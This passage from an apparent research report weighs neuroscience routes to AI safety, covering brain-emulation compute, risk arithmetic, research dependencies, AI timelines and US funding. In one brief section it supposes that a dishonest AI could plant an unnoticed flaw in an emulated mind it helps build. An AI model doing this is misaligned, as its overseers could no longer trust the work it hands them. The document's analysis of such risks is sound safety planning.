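Starting from 30,000 neurons instead would raise the total to about 1.4 billion. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has run a brain simulation on 11.2 million cores. If those cores were as fast as the ones used for the original figure, LineShine would need about 77 hours for each simulated second, or more than 750 years for a simulated day. Mineault and colleagues mention methods that could in theory make these calculations about 100 times faster, which would reduce the 77 hours to about 46 minutes.

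A recent simulation of a mouse's cortex can be used to check the assumption that computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons. UEC (2025), a university in Tokyo that took part, describes a model with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post, reports that each simulated second took about 32 seconds. If the run used all 145,728 computing nodes reported for the project, with 48 cores each, it needed about 62,000 core-hours per simulated second. Proportional growth from the smaller models predicts about 90,000 for nine million neurons. The estimate is therefore reasonable up to the size of a mouse cortex, though a human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as that model.

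GeekWire reports that the team built the mouse model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. These databases combine measurements from many animals, so the model was also not a copy of any one mouse.

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains if the neurons are simple enough. In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran such a simulation at 1/120th of natural speed, covering about five minutes of biological time. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a run on LineShine with about twice as many synapses.

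| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | About 9 million | 26 billion | Many segments | 145,728 nodes |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simplified | 14,012 graphics processors |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Single point | 11.2 million cores |

Neither of the human-sized models is an emulation of a person. The Fudan team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. Feng and colleagues also worked from MRI data, drew connection strengths at random from a bell curve, and left out learning because too little is known about its rules. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations does not yet match fMRI signals.

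The model is far from a copy of a real person's brain, as one of its methods for saving computer memory shows. Instead of storing each synapse, the program can recreate the same one from a random-number generator whenever the neuron fires. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to about a fifth. Recreating synapses this way works only because the model's connections are random. In a real person, the strength of a synapse may hold part of a memory, so an emulation would have to store it. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses would need about 2.7 petabytes.

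Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. Feng and colleagues' measurements show why the connections matter. The average message between processors was 357 bytes, but network links work best with messages of several thousand bytes. Sending each message separately would use only about 4% of a link's capacity, so their program groups messages going the same way.

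The LessWrong analysis estimates that one emulation running at natural speed, with neurons modeled in intermediate detail at five segments each, would need the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 an hour per processor, 20,000 would cost $40,000 an hour, about 200 times the cost of a highly paid professional.

It would also be difficult to run such an emulation much faster than a human brain. The program simulates brain activity in steps of 100 microseconds, and every processor has to finish one step before any can begin the next. At natural speed, the processors can take up to 100 microseconds to compute each step. At five times natural speed, they can take up to 20 microseconds, and updating the neurons takes about 11 of those. At ten times natural speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too little to update the neurons,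 even before the processors exchange messages.

If these figures are right, people would not have to deal with early emulations that think thousands of times faster than they do, but an emulation of a trusted scientist also could not do years of safety research in a few days. More efficient models might change both conclusions, although a simplified copy would need new tests to show that it was still faithful.

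### Understanding the brain before copying it

Byrnes would welcome emulations but expects researchers to learn enough to build brain-like AI first. A brain contains far too much detail to measure and simulate in full, so researchers must decide which details matter, which requires understanding what the brain is doing. Once they understood its learning methods, someone could use them in an AI system without copying any particular person.

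One reply is Sandberg and Bostrom's view that people can copy a brain without understanding all of it. The fruit fly model's success with feeding and grooming partly supports this view, but the model left out learning, Byrnes's main concern.

A second reply is to collect the data early. If complete human wiring diagrams existed before anyone understood the brain's algorithms, emulation and brain-like AI might become possible at nearly the same time. Byrnes supports brain mapping partly because he thinks this would at least make emulation a realistic option.

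However, he gives reasons why emulation might come years later. Computer chips might run the brain's algorithms best in a different form, and translating someone's memories into that form could lose information. Developers of brain-like AI could also replace any part they didn't understand with an artificial one, whereas an emulation needs the person's own version. For example, if a memory depended partly on which genes were active inside a cell, only someone copying the person would need to reproduce that.

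### The danger of partial success

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that emulation research is harmful unless it succeeds completely. According to the post, a true emulation could help humanity survive the development of AI, but researchers would produce many partial emulations first because some parts of the brain are much easier to copy than others. AI companies could use the partial emulations to make their systems more capable long before anyone had copied the parts that make people humane.

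Suppose the research has a probability p of producing a full emulation in time, that success would lower the risk of disaster by b, and that partial success would raise it by d. The research reduces the overall risk only if

p · b > (1 − p) · d

If p is 5% and b is 10 percentage points, the expected benefit is half a percentage point. Partial results would cancel it if they raised the risk by just over half a point. Mineault and colleagues reply that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives, but this concerns only b, so it doesn't answer the objection.

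The author argues that using machine learning to fill gaps in the biological data, which some people hope would avoid the problem, would make the copy less human. A training program might find a learning rule that works as well as the brain's for 30 seconds of behaviour but leads to quite different thoughts over a month. Leaving learning out would keep the brain's most powerful methods away from AI companies, but the copy would work for about a minute, and the author considers such a mind no more useful than a language model. A secret project would have to hide its discoveries for many years, and the author thinks it probably couldn't.

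The argument is plausible but hard to test. Few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI in recent years. The author, who does not claim expertise in neuroscience, thinks this is because the field has not yet progressed far enough to be dangerous, though mapping the brain's wiring may be an exception.

The LessWrong analysis gives some evidence against the objection, although it is also sceptical of emulation. It assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress and that a $100 million investment would be 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending. Multiplying these gives 0.21%, so the investment would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day for each year remaining until then. This suggests that the next $100 million would speed up AI very little, but the estimate is much less reliable for a project close to success, because a single discovery about how the cortex learns could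 matter more than the historical average suggests.

### A 2026 estimate of what the research is worth

The LessWrong analysis also estimates how much emulation research would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The author expects human-level AI to arrive before emulation. Building emulations would then probably take at least another year, even with AI's help, and by then AI systems would do most work far more cheaply than emulations could. Emulations would therefore matter mainly if governments agreed to a moratorium on further AI development and it lasted long enough to finish building them.

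For an investment of $100 million before human-level AI arrives, the author multiplies three numbers:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that the investment brings emulations in before a moratorium collapses, when they would otherwise have come too late | 0.3% |
| Chance of a world where emulations are useful and governments agree to a moratorium | 1% |
| Reduction in existential risk if emulations arrive in time | 10 percentage points |

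The product is 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million.

The 0.3% comes from a simple model of the moratorium. If it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build and the investment saves Δ months, the chance that the saving makes the difference is approximately

h · Δ · e^(−hT)

The calculation uses T = 12 and Δ = 0.3. The result is highest, at about 0.9%, if a moratorium lasts 12 months on average. The final estimate is lower, at 0.3%, because the timing is unlikely to be so favourable. This estimate is robust, since the formula still gives about 0.2% with an average of either three months or ten years.

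The 0.3 months is more doubtful. The author assumes that if human-level AI is five years away, everything the field does before then will save only one month, because advanced AI would quickly redo most of that work. The author credits the investment with 30% of that month. But AI can't shorten every experiment, since neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature. If the field's work saved six months instead of one, the investment would be worth about six times as much. The 1% is a judgement about politics, and raising it to 10% would make the investment worth ten times as much. The author says the ideas are their own, but that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the supporting calculations.

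Whether three in a million is poor value depends on what it is compared with. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the investment would save 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,200 each. That would be cheap for a medical programme, but the author compares it with other ways of reducing existential risk and concludes that $10 million might be worth spending, while $1 billion would not be.

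In this scenario, governments would also have to distrust advanced AI enough to stop developing it, yet trust it enough to help build and check emulated human minds. A dishonest AI could introduce an unnoticed flaw into an emulation. Emulations would therefore be most useful in a fairly narrow case, where AI systems are reliable at supervised science but not safe enough to be given power.

The author also doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI system, since developers can inspect language models closely and test them extensively. But researchers could also read every number in an emulation, and in both cases they would struggle to interpret what they found. A related claim is that nobody needs an emulation as a model of human values, because language models have already learned about those values from text. This argument is weaker, because a system can describe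 values accurately without acting on them.

Maximilian Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay and co-wrote Zanichelli and colleagues' report, has also lost some confidence in emulation as a safety measure. But the other uses for emulation that his essay describes, such as trying mental health experiments on a computer before running them on living subjects, could justify the research even if emulation arrived too late to make AI safer.

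### The moral status of an emulation

An emulation might itself be able to suffer. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that reproducing a brain's functions on a computer would not necessarily make the copy conscious. If a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of, as functionalism holds, the copy would be conscious. Even a conscious copy would not necessarily be the same person as the original.

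Asking an emulation whether it is conscious would not settle the question. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, quotes one respondent who explained why. A faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, keep expressing enthusiasm whether or not it was conscious.

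The uncertainty affects the safety strategy because many of the proposed uses would be serious wrongs if the emulation were a person. Researchers might run thousands of copies, edit out unwanted traits, or switch off a copy that failed a test. To produce training data for a cheaper version, they might have to run the original emulation through what it would experience as years of life. The survey also raises the danger of having one's mind run on a system controlled by someone with different interests.

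Consent would not fully solve these problems. A volunteer could agree to the scan, which would destroy their brain, but *Uploading Brain into Computer* asks whether the emulation would be bound by a contract it had no part in signing. The emulation would remember signing, but might still change its mind. Respecting a change of mind would mean giving the emulation some freedom to refuse work or leave the project, and its developers would have less control if it turned out to be dangerous.

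## Whether the approaches depend on one another and can arrive in time

Mineault and colleagues argue for pursuing their proposals in parallel, because progress in one area speeds up progress in others. For example, better recordings could lead to more detailed digital twins, which could help researchers design better cognitive architectures (formal models of how a mind represents the world, reasons and makes decisions). Better interpretability tools could help neuroscientists check their theories of neural circuits, and perhaps lead to better goals for training AI.

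Two approaches can be related in several ways:

- One may need the other's output. A sensory digital twin can't exist without recordings.
- One may speed up the other, which could also proceed alone.
- One may check the other's results without helping to produce them.
- One may replace the other, if both would solve the same safety problem.

Progress in one approach advances another mainly when the second approach needs the first or can move faster because of it. When two approaches could replace each other, success in one makes the other less valuable, though a funder may still want to support both in case one fails.

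### Testing the links

The table applies these relations to nine lines of research. D marks a link that researchers have demonstrated at least once, P marks one that is plausible but largely untested, and A marks one that supporters have only asserted. The last two columns include some methods outside the nine.

| Approach | Needs | Sped up by | Checked by | Could be replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
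| Recording many neurons | None of the others | Digital twins trained on other animals, which reduce the recording time for each new one (D) | – | Wiring plus a known task (D for motion vision in flies, A for mammals) |
| Model of the visual cortex | Recordings (D) | Interpretability tools (P) | New recordings from living animals (D) | Human behavioural data (D for some gains in robustness) |
| Fly simulated from its wiring | A fly connectome (D) | Recordings that help set missing values (P) | Activating and silencing neurons in flies (D) | – |
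| Virtual animals | Recordings of movement or neural activity (D) | Wiring maps (P), sensory twins (A) | Recordings from real animals (D) | – |
| Mouse wiring map | None of the others | Methods developed on smaller brains (P) | – | Statistical rules about which neurons connect (A) |
| Reward circuits | Recordings of reward signals (D in songbirds) | A mouse wiring map (P) | Stimulating the circuits in animals (D) | An evolutionary curriculum (A) |
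| Training AI on human brain data | Only brain scans of people (D) | Better recording methods for people (P) | Interpretability tools (P) | Behavioural data or another AI model's activity (D for some skills) |
| Neuroscience methods for interpretability | None of the others | – | AI models with known faults (D) | Tools from AI research alone (P) |
| Human emulation | A human wiring map, measurements of cells and synapses, and rules of learning (P) | Models of smaller animals (P) | Tests developed on those animals (P) | AI with selected human traits (A) |

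In most of the demonstrated links, researchers either use measurements of animals to build models of their brains or make measurements to check a model. The links from a brain model to a safer AI system are much less certain. Mineault and colleagues are right that the approaches are connected, but the evidence mostly shows that neuroscience projects help one another.

Two of the nine approaches can proceed with little help from the rest. Engineers can fine-tune a language model on existing fMRI scans without a connectome or recordings of single neurons, and interpretability researchers need only an AI model they can inspect. Cognitive architectures don't require digital twins either. The roadmap proposes building these architectures by collecting human behaviour on many experimental tasks and training models to reproduce it, and it describes existing technology as good enough for this.

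Mineault and colleagues also suggest combining sensory twins with fine-tuning on human data. Recordings from animals would show in fine detail how the brain represents images, while data from people would show the broader categories people use. The idea is sensible, but testing it requires comparing a model trained on both kinds of data with models trained on only one.

Of these approaches, human emulation depends on the most other work. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists about the physical basis of memory. About 71% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its connections and their strengths. But when asked what else might be needed to read a memory from a static snapshot of a brain, 46.5% chose measurements of changing neural activity, the most common answer. Their median estimate of the chance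 that a preserved brain's structure could in theory support a successful emulation was about 40%.

Mineault and colleagues consider it impractical, and perhaps impossible, to measure the electrical behaviour of every cell and synapse in one brain. They suggest measuring samples of each cell type instead. Patch-seq, for instance, records a cell's electrical activity, shape and active genes together. Software could then use these examples to assign properties to the cells in a wiring map. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge, so a complete human wiring map would still leave much of the brain's function unknown.

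The larval zebrafish offers a good test of how much the approaches help one another. According to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language article, researchers are mapping the larva's whole brain, combining wiring, molecular cell types and neural activity. Modellers could train one forecasting model on activity alone, one on activity plus the correct wiring, and one on activity plus shuffled wiring. If the correct wiring clearly improved forecasts in unfamiliar conditions, the case for joint projects would be much stronger.

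### What follows for a funder

If an approach needs several inputs, it can't be ready before the last of them arrives:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + c

T₁ to Tₙ are the dates when the inputs become available, and c is the time it takes to combine them. Suppose a human wiring map becomes available in 2040, measurements of all the cell types in 2045 and the rules of learning in 2060. Spending enough to finish the map in 2030 would not bring emulation forward, because it would still need the rules of learning.

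Each additional input a project needs also lowers the chance that everything arrives in time. If three inputs each have an independent 50% chance of arriving in time, the chance that all three do is only 12.5%. But if any one of three approaches would be enough, and each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Parallel funding makes most sense when the approaches can substitute for one another in this way.

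This supports the roadmap's recommendation to work at several levels of description, since nobody knows which details matter for safety. But the 49% is probably too optimistic, because the approaches could fail for the same reason. For example, if people behave safely mostly because of laws and upbringing, better brain models at every level might contribute little.

Parallel work is wasteful when one bottleneck delays everything else. The roadmap's projects for the next seven years include reconstructing the circuits behind robust behaviour and simulating a whole mouse cortex with simple point neurons. The 2025 simulation on Fugaku already used more detailed neurons, but it did not reproduce the cortex of any real mouse. Faster simulation would therefore add little until better biological data arrives. Mineault and colleagues identify data as the main bottleneck for detailed models.

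Funding the later steps before the bottleneck is gone can make sense, because building a model can show what to measure next. For instance, the fly simulation's failures drew attention to neuropeptides and background activity. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting detailed data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same individual animal, in worms, zebrafish and flies, to find out which details an emulation needs. This is a good use of parallel work because these animals are small enough for researchers to test the whole process before paying to scale it up.

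### How quickly AI is moving

Even strong links would not help if the results came too late. METR, which tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR calculated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) also gives about four months.

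The table shows how much each quantity would grow in three years if its trend continued. The figures for recording and computing come from the roadmap.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | 5.2 years | 1.5 times |
| The same, with a concerted and well-funded effort | 2 years | 2.8 times |
| Neurons imaged at once | 1.6 years | 3.7 times |
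| Computing power used for AI | 6 to 10 months | 12 to 64 times |
| Length of task that AI systems complete | About 4 months | About 500 times |

Mineault and colleagues write that AI is advancing much faster than neural recording. They think a two-year doubling time for electrodes is feasible, but even then, recording every neuron in a mouse would not be possible until about 2055, compared with about 2101 on the current trend.

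The table gives only a rough idea of the gap because it compares different kinds of quantities. Recording twice as many neurons doesn't mean understanding twice as much, and one well-designed experiment could matter more than recording a million more neurons. The AI trend may not last. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a 16-hour horizon grew 500-fold, it would reach about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work.

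### When each might arrive

Forecasts for advanced AI vary widely. In its July 2026 list of questions, the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. These later dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and are based on a demanding definition, under which the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

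Forecasts for brain models vary even more. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation and what will it mean for science?* (May 2026) gives three to eight years for emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly, and a few decades for a human. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the paper from the National Science Foundation workshop, predicts a coarse copy of the mouse brain on brain-inspired hardware within five years. Its twenty-year goal is a working digital twin of the human brain and peripheral nerves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes an estimate of about a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064 to Sandberg and Bostrom.

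| Result | Forecast date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations of the larval zebrafish and fruit fly | 2029–2034 | Allen Institute |
| Coarse digital twin of a mouse brain | 2031 | *NeuroAI and Beyond* |
| First general AI system | 2032 | Metaculus |
| Emulation of the worm *C. elegans* | 2045 | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues |
| Digital twin of a human brain | 2046 | *NeuroAI and Beyond* |
| AGI, on the demanding definition | 2047–2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
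| Emulation of a mouse | 2065 | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues |
| Emulation of a human | 2125 | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues |

The survey's median date for the worm is later than the Allen Institute's range for the fly, which has a far larger brain. The two groups may define emulation differently. The institute's article presents the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so its estimate probably reflects the views of people who work on emulation and have reason to be hopeful. The survey reached a broader group, but only 7% of the conference participants and 12% of the memory specialists who received it responded. It also closed in October 2024, the month FlyWire published its map.

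*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) notes that, after years of failed attempts, simulations of the worm's whole brain have only recently begun to work, and they reproduce just a few behaviours imperfectly. A complete emulation of a fly by 2029 therefore seems unlikely, though better models of particular fly circuits are quite likely.

If general AI arrives around 2032, human brain emulation will almost certainly come too late unless AI itself speeds up the work. If general AI arrives around 2050, emulation would be ready in time only on the most optimistic schedules. Timing is a much weaker objection to research that doesn't need new measuring technology.

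### Whether the gap can close

AI is already speeding up brain mapping. When researchers began mapping the worm in the early 1970s, they hoped a computer would trace its neurons, but within about two years they switched to photographic prints and coloured markers. The reconstruction of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026, relied almost entirely on AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. One generative model filled in the small gaps between blocks of tissue so other software could follow neurons across them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

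People still have to correct errors and identify cell types, and AI can't speed up every step. If it makes a share f of a project k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Under the Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse connectome, imaging would take five of the 17 years. If the other 12 years of work followed the imaging and AI made that work ten times faster, the project would take 6.2 years, about 2.7 times faster than planned. Even if analysis were instant, the imaging would still take five years unless someone paid for more microscopes.

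Help from AI may also come too late. AI systems that could do most of neuroscience on their own might already be powerful enough to be dangerous. The most useful help would come from narrow tools that speed up mapping, such as tracing software.

Governments or companies could also slow AI down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for coordination on the pace of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). That pause shows that companies can stop briefly, but brain research needs years. Political support for a long slowdown is also doubtful. The Associated Press reported that President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*,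 September 2026).

On current trends, a one-year slowdown in AI would give researchers time to increase the number of neurons they can record at once by about 14% with electrodes and about 54% with imaging. That could help a nearly finished project, but would make little difference to human emulation. A slowdown would help even less if it also restricted the AI tools that neuroscientists use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that emulation has different bottlenecks from deep learning, so a change in the pace of AI might not affect both equally.

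Brain research could also be worthwhile without making AI safer. The Allen Institute's article suggests using brain emulations to study Alzheimer's disease, addiction and other disorders, and to test drugs. Mineault and colleagues expect better recording tools to bring new treatments into use sooner. These benefits are a good reason for health funders to pay for some of the work, although medical uses of emulation are still mostly hopes. The medical benefits do not answer the timing objection, and the best project for medicine may differ from the best one for AI safety. For instance, a health funder might prefer to map tissue from patients with Alzheimer's disease, while a safety funder might prefer to record how healthy animals respond to adversarial images.

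### What could produce results by 2029

Interpretability is the approach most likely to produce useful results within about three years, because researchers already have the models and tools. They could soon learn whether ideas from neuroscience help auditors find hidden faults.

Fine-tuning on brain data could also be tested quickly. Scanning ten people for ten hours each would take a laboratory five weeks at 20 hours a week. The laboratory could then test whether the data made a model more honest or careful than behavioural data did. A negative result would be useful too, since it could save funders from paying for a much larger dataset.

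For models of the visual cortex, the most urgent task is to make the missing measurement of how neurons respond to adversarial images, which researchers can do in mice and macaques with existing methods. If the neurons prove no more robust than the best artificial networks, copying them is unlikely to improve on adversarial training. Researchers could also improve fly and zebrafish models by 2029, which would help them develop tests of whether a brain model is accurate.

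Virtual animals will probably improve in the same period, but a convincing twin of a whole mammal would need far more data on natural behaviour. A complete mouse connectome is also unlikely by 2029, but a map of some reward circuits is more realistic. The PRISM experiment covered 0.01 cubic millimetres in September 2025. If its developers achieved their planned tenfold growth each year, they would reach ten cubic millimetres in September 2028, the size of the pilot volume that Marblestone and Payne propose. Neuroscientists would then have to find out what the mapped neurons respond to in living animals, so a reward function that engineers could use in AI would probably take longer.

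## How the research is organised and funded

Who pays for these projects also affects whether they can finish in time. Public programmes, research institutes, charities and companies fund brain research, but they differ in how long they commit money, who decides how to spend it and whether they share the results.

### Why ordinary grants fit badly

A university laboratory typically gets a grant for a few years to answer a particular question. Students and junior researchers do much of the work, and they need papers to advance their careers. Mapping a brain or building a new recording system takes many engineers, and much of their work, such as maintaining microscopes and fixing software, never leads to a paper. Marblestone and Payne argue that academic laboratories can't keep dozens of engineers working towards a single five-year goal, because grants are short and young professors have to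 earn tenure.

Grants are also often too small. On 31 August 2026 the BRAIN Initiative, a large US public programme for brain-research technology, announced a new grant for studying brain circuits. According to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026), the grant offers about $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators. That is roughly $170,000 to $330,000 per investigator, which might pay for one or two employees in each laboratory. The brain-mapping project that Marblestone and Payne propose would cost $30 million a year.

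Datasets also need maintenance after a grant ends. *Inventing the Future* (2025), the NIH BRAIN Initiative's ten-year plan, describes nearly 12 petabytes of data in nine repositories. It lists long-term maintenance as a concern because the funding comes in grant cycles.

Companies can hire engineers more easily, but they struggle to profit from data that everyone can use. Suppose a connectome costs $30 million to make and is worth $1 million to each of 100 organisations. Its total value would be $100 million, but a company that made it and gave it away would get only $1 million of that. Marblestone and Payne conclude that a dedicated, temporary organisation is the only realistic solution. This is too strong, because a consortium led from Princeton mapped the fly brain and Google developed PATHFINDER, although neither was an ordinary grant project.

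### Five ways to organise the work

The table compares five forms. The figures for focused research organisations (FROs) come from Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026), a newsletter issue produced with PL Neuro, which invests in neurotechnology.

| Form and example | Money | Duration | Who decides | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public programme: BRAIN Initiative | $429 million in fiscal 2026 | Congress sets the budget every year | Officials at ten public health institutes, after peer review | Shares data through nine repositories |
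| Research institute: Allen Institute | Began with $100 million from its founder, Paul Allen | No fixed end | Its own board and scientific leaders | Publishes large datasets |
| FRO: E11 Bio | Typically $50–100 million for an FRO | Typically 5–7 years | A full-time team working towards agreed milestones | Began publishing data and tools in 2025 |
| Philanthropy: Foresight Institute, Amaranth Foundation | Private gifts; Foresight uses an endowment | Depends on the donors | The foundation | Depends on who receives the money |
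| Company: Eon Systems | Investors' money | As long as investors keep paying | Founders and investors | Released a video of its virtual fly and an explanation before any scientific paper |

An institute is probably the best place to maintain a dataset for decades because, unlike a focused research organisation (FRO), it doesn't have to close after five years. For example, the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections supplied data for the 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex. An FRO suits a narrower task with a clear end, such as making brain mapping ten times cheaper.

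### The BRAIN Initiative's budget

The BRAIN Initiative began in 2013, and ten institutes and centres of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) run it. Congress has funded it in two ways. Base funding comes through the institutes' ordinary budgets. The 21st Century Cures Act, a law from 2016, added an amount that Congress had fixed in advance for each fiscal year from 2017 to 2026. (A US fiscal year starts in the previous October.)

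The figures below, in millions of dollars, come mainly from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The last row shows what the figures would be if Congress left base funding unchanged.

| Fiscal year | Base funding | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
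| 2027, with unchanged base funding | 234 | 0 | 234 |

The budget fell by 53% between its peak in 2023 and 2025. This happened because Congress cut base funding by about half when the Cures Act payment tripled in 2023, and did not restore it when the payments shrank again.

In early 2026 Congress approved $429 million for the BRAIN Initiative for fiscal 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). That was a third more than the year before, but The Transmitter reports that almost all of the increase was a scheduled rise in Cures Act money. Those payments have now ended. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million for 2027, which would double the initiative's base funding.

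Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by November 2026. The House bill contains no direct Cures Act funding, according to a summary from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that Congress has frozen federal spending at last year's levels until 11 December. The White House wants rules that give political appointees more control over grants. Congress has blocked those rules until 11 December, but the Senate's bill does not appear to extend the block.

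Money that Congress approves can also reach laboratories late. FABBS (2026), a federation of scientific societies that lobbies for research funding, told Congress that halfway through fiscal 2026 the NIH had committed only about 15% of its budget for outside research. The new circuits grant gave scientists 38 days to apply, which favours teams that already work together.

### What the money is meant to achieve

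The BRAIN Initiative's ten-year plan, published in November 2025, sets four priorities: connecting the programme's databases, developing treatments that target particular brain circuits, speeding up research on humans, and NeuroAI. The NeuroAI work would begin with data challenges and small grants in the first two years, use benchmarks to select and refine the best results in years three to five, and then scale up the successful approaches with a focus on health.

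Officials promise attention to privacy, fairness, bias and autonomy, but the plan has no goal of making advanced AI systems safe. This affects which projects get funded. Scientific reviewers score the applications, and officials then choose among the well-scored ones, partly by how well they fit NIH priorities. An application that would help AI safety has no advantage at that stage unless it also serves one of the stated priorities.

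The BRAIN Initiative based its new plan on an internal survey of about 100 people who work for it, and outside researchers commented on the results. Outside groups of neuroscientists had chaired the discussions behind its two earlier plans. In The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*, Anthony Movshon of New York University calls the new plan thoughtful but says it is vague about how to reach its goals. He also doubts how much the initiative can add to NeuroAI when industry already invests heavily in it.

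The programme has lost leaders as well as money. The directors of two NIH institutes lead it jointly, but one institute has had an acting director since June 2024, and the Trump administration removed the head of the other, Walter Koroshetz. Joshua Sanes, an emeritus professor at Harvard, guesses that the United States will not reach the plan's goals within ten years if current political trends continue. Moriel Zelikowsky of the University of Utah says some proposals no longer have anywhere to apply for funding, because the initiative used to pay for risky work with new tools that did not fit elsewhere at the NIH. This is a problem for the 2024 roadmap, because many of its proposals need this kind of work.

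The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has been considering its own NeuroAI agenda. *NeuroAI and Beyond* came out of an August 2025 workshop attended by about seventy researchers and programme managers, and it bases its agenda on gaps in what AI can do. Some of its goals would also improve safety, including robots with formal safety guarantees and AI systems that can estimate their own uncertainty. But it places robots that can recognise the ethical and safety features of their own actions 10 to 20 years away, in the same period as much more autonomous robots.

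### Focused research organisations

Convergent Research, a non-profit that Marblestone co-founded in 2021, has put $400 million into a dozen FROs, according to Neurotech Futures. That averages about $33 million each, less than the $50 million to $100 million usually quoted for an FRO, so some are probably smaller or have not yet received all their funding. E11 Bio was one of the first.

Marblestone and Payne want Congress to fund a new FRO through the NSF to map five small mammal brains. They propose a goal for each year:

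1. Install the microscopes and release images of ten cubic millimetres of brain.
2. Complete the connectome of a male mouse, labelled with the major neurotransmitters and cell types.
3. Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer that any AI laboratory can use.
4. Add three more species and invite AI safety researchers to search the maps for useful circuits.
5. Finish the datasets and open the facility to outside users, who would pay only its costs.

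Milestones like these let a funder notice early if a project is failing, which is harder when researchers have promised only to investigate a question. But the second milestone looks unrealistic, because the team would have to increase the mapped volume fiftyfold in a year. Payne's own plan for E11 Bio assumed only tenfold growth.

FROs have some political support. Neurotech Futures quotes a White House report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, which recommends them and says that mapping a mammal's brain needs a sustained engineering team, "not a student on a three-year cycle".

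An FRO is temporary, so its people and equipment eventually go elsewhere. Forest Neurotech, an FRO founded in 2023, develops ultrasound tools for imaging the whole brain. Its team helped found Merge Labs, a company that launched in 2026 with $252 million, and the two organisations still work together. This shows that charitable money can attract far larger private investment. But a funder who pays for a tool for its safety value may have little say in what its developers do next.

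### Philanthropy and private investment

The Foresight Institute is unusual in funding brain research explicitly for AI safety. It has grant programmes for neurotechnology and whole brain emulation, and its endowment is meant to pay for annual grants and help fund a grand prize for achieving emulation. The grants support several approaches in parallel, which makes sense while nobody knows which will work. The prize would need separate conditions to reward safety as well.

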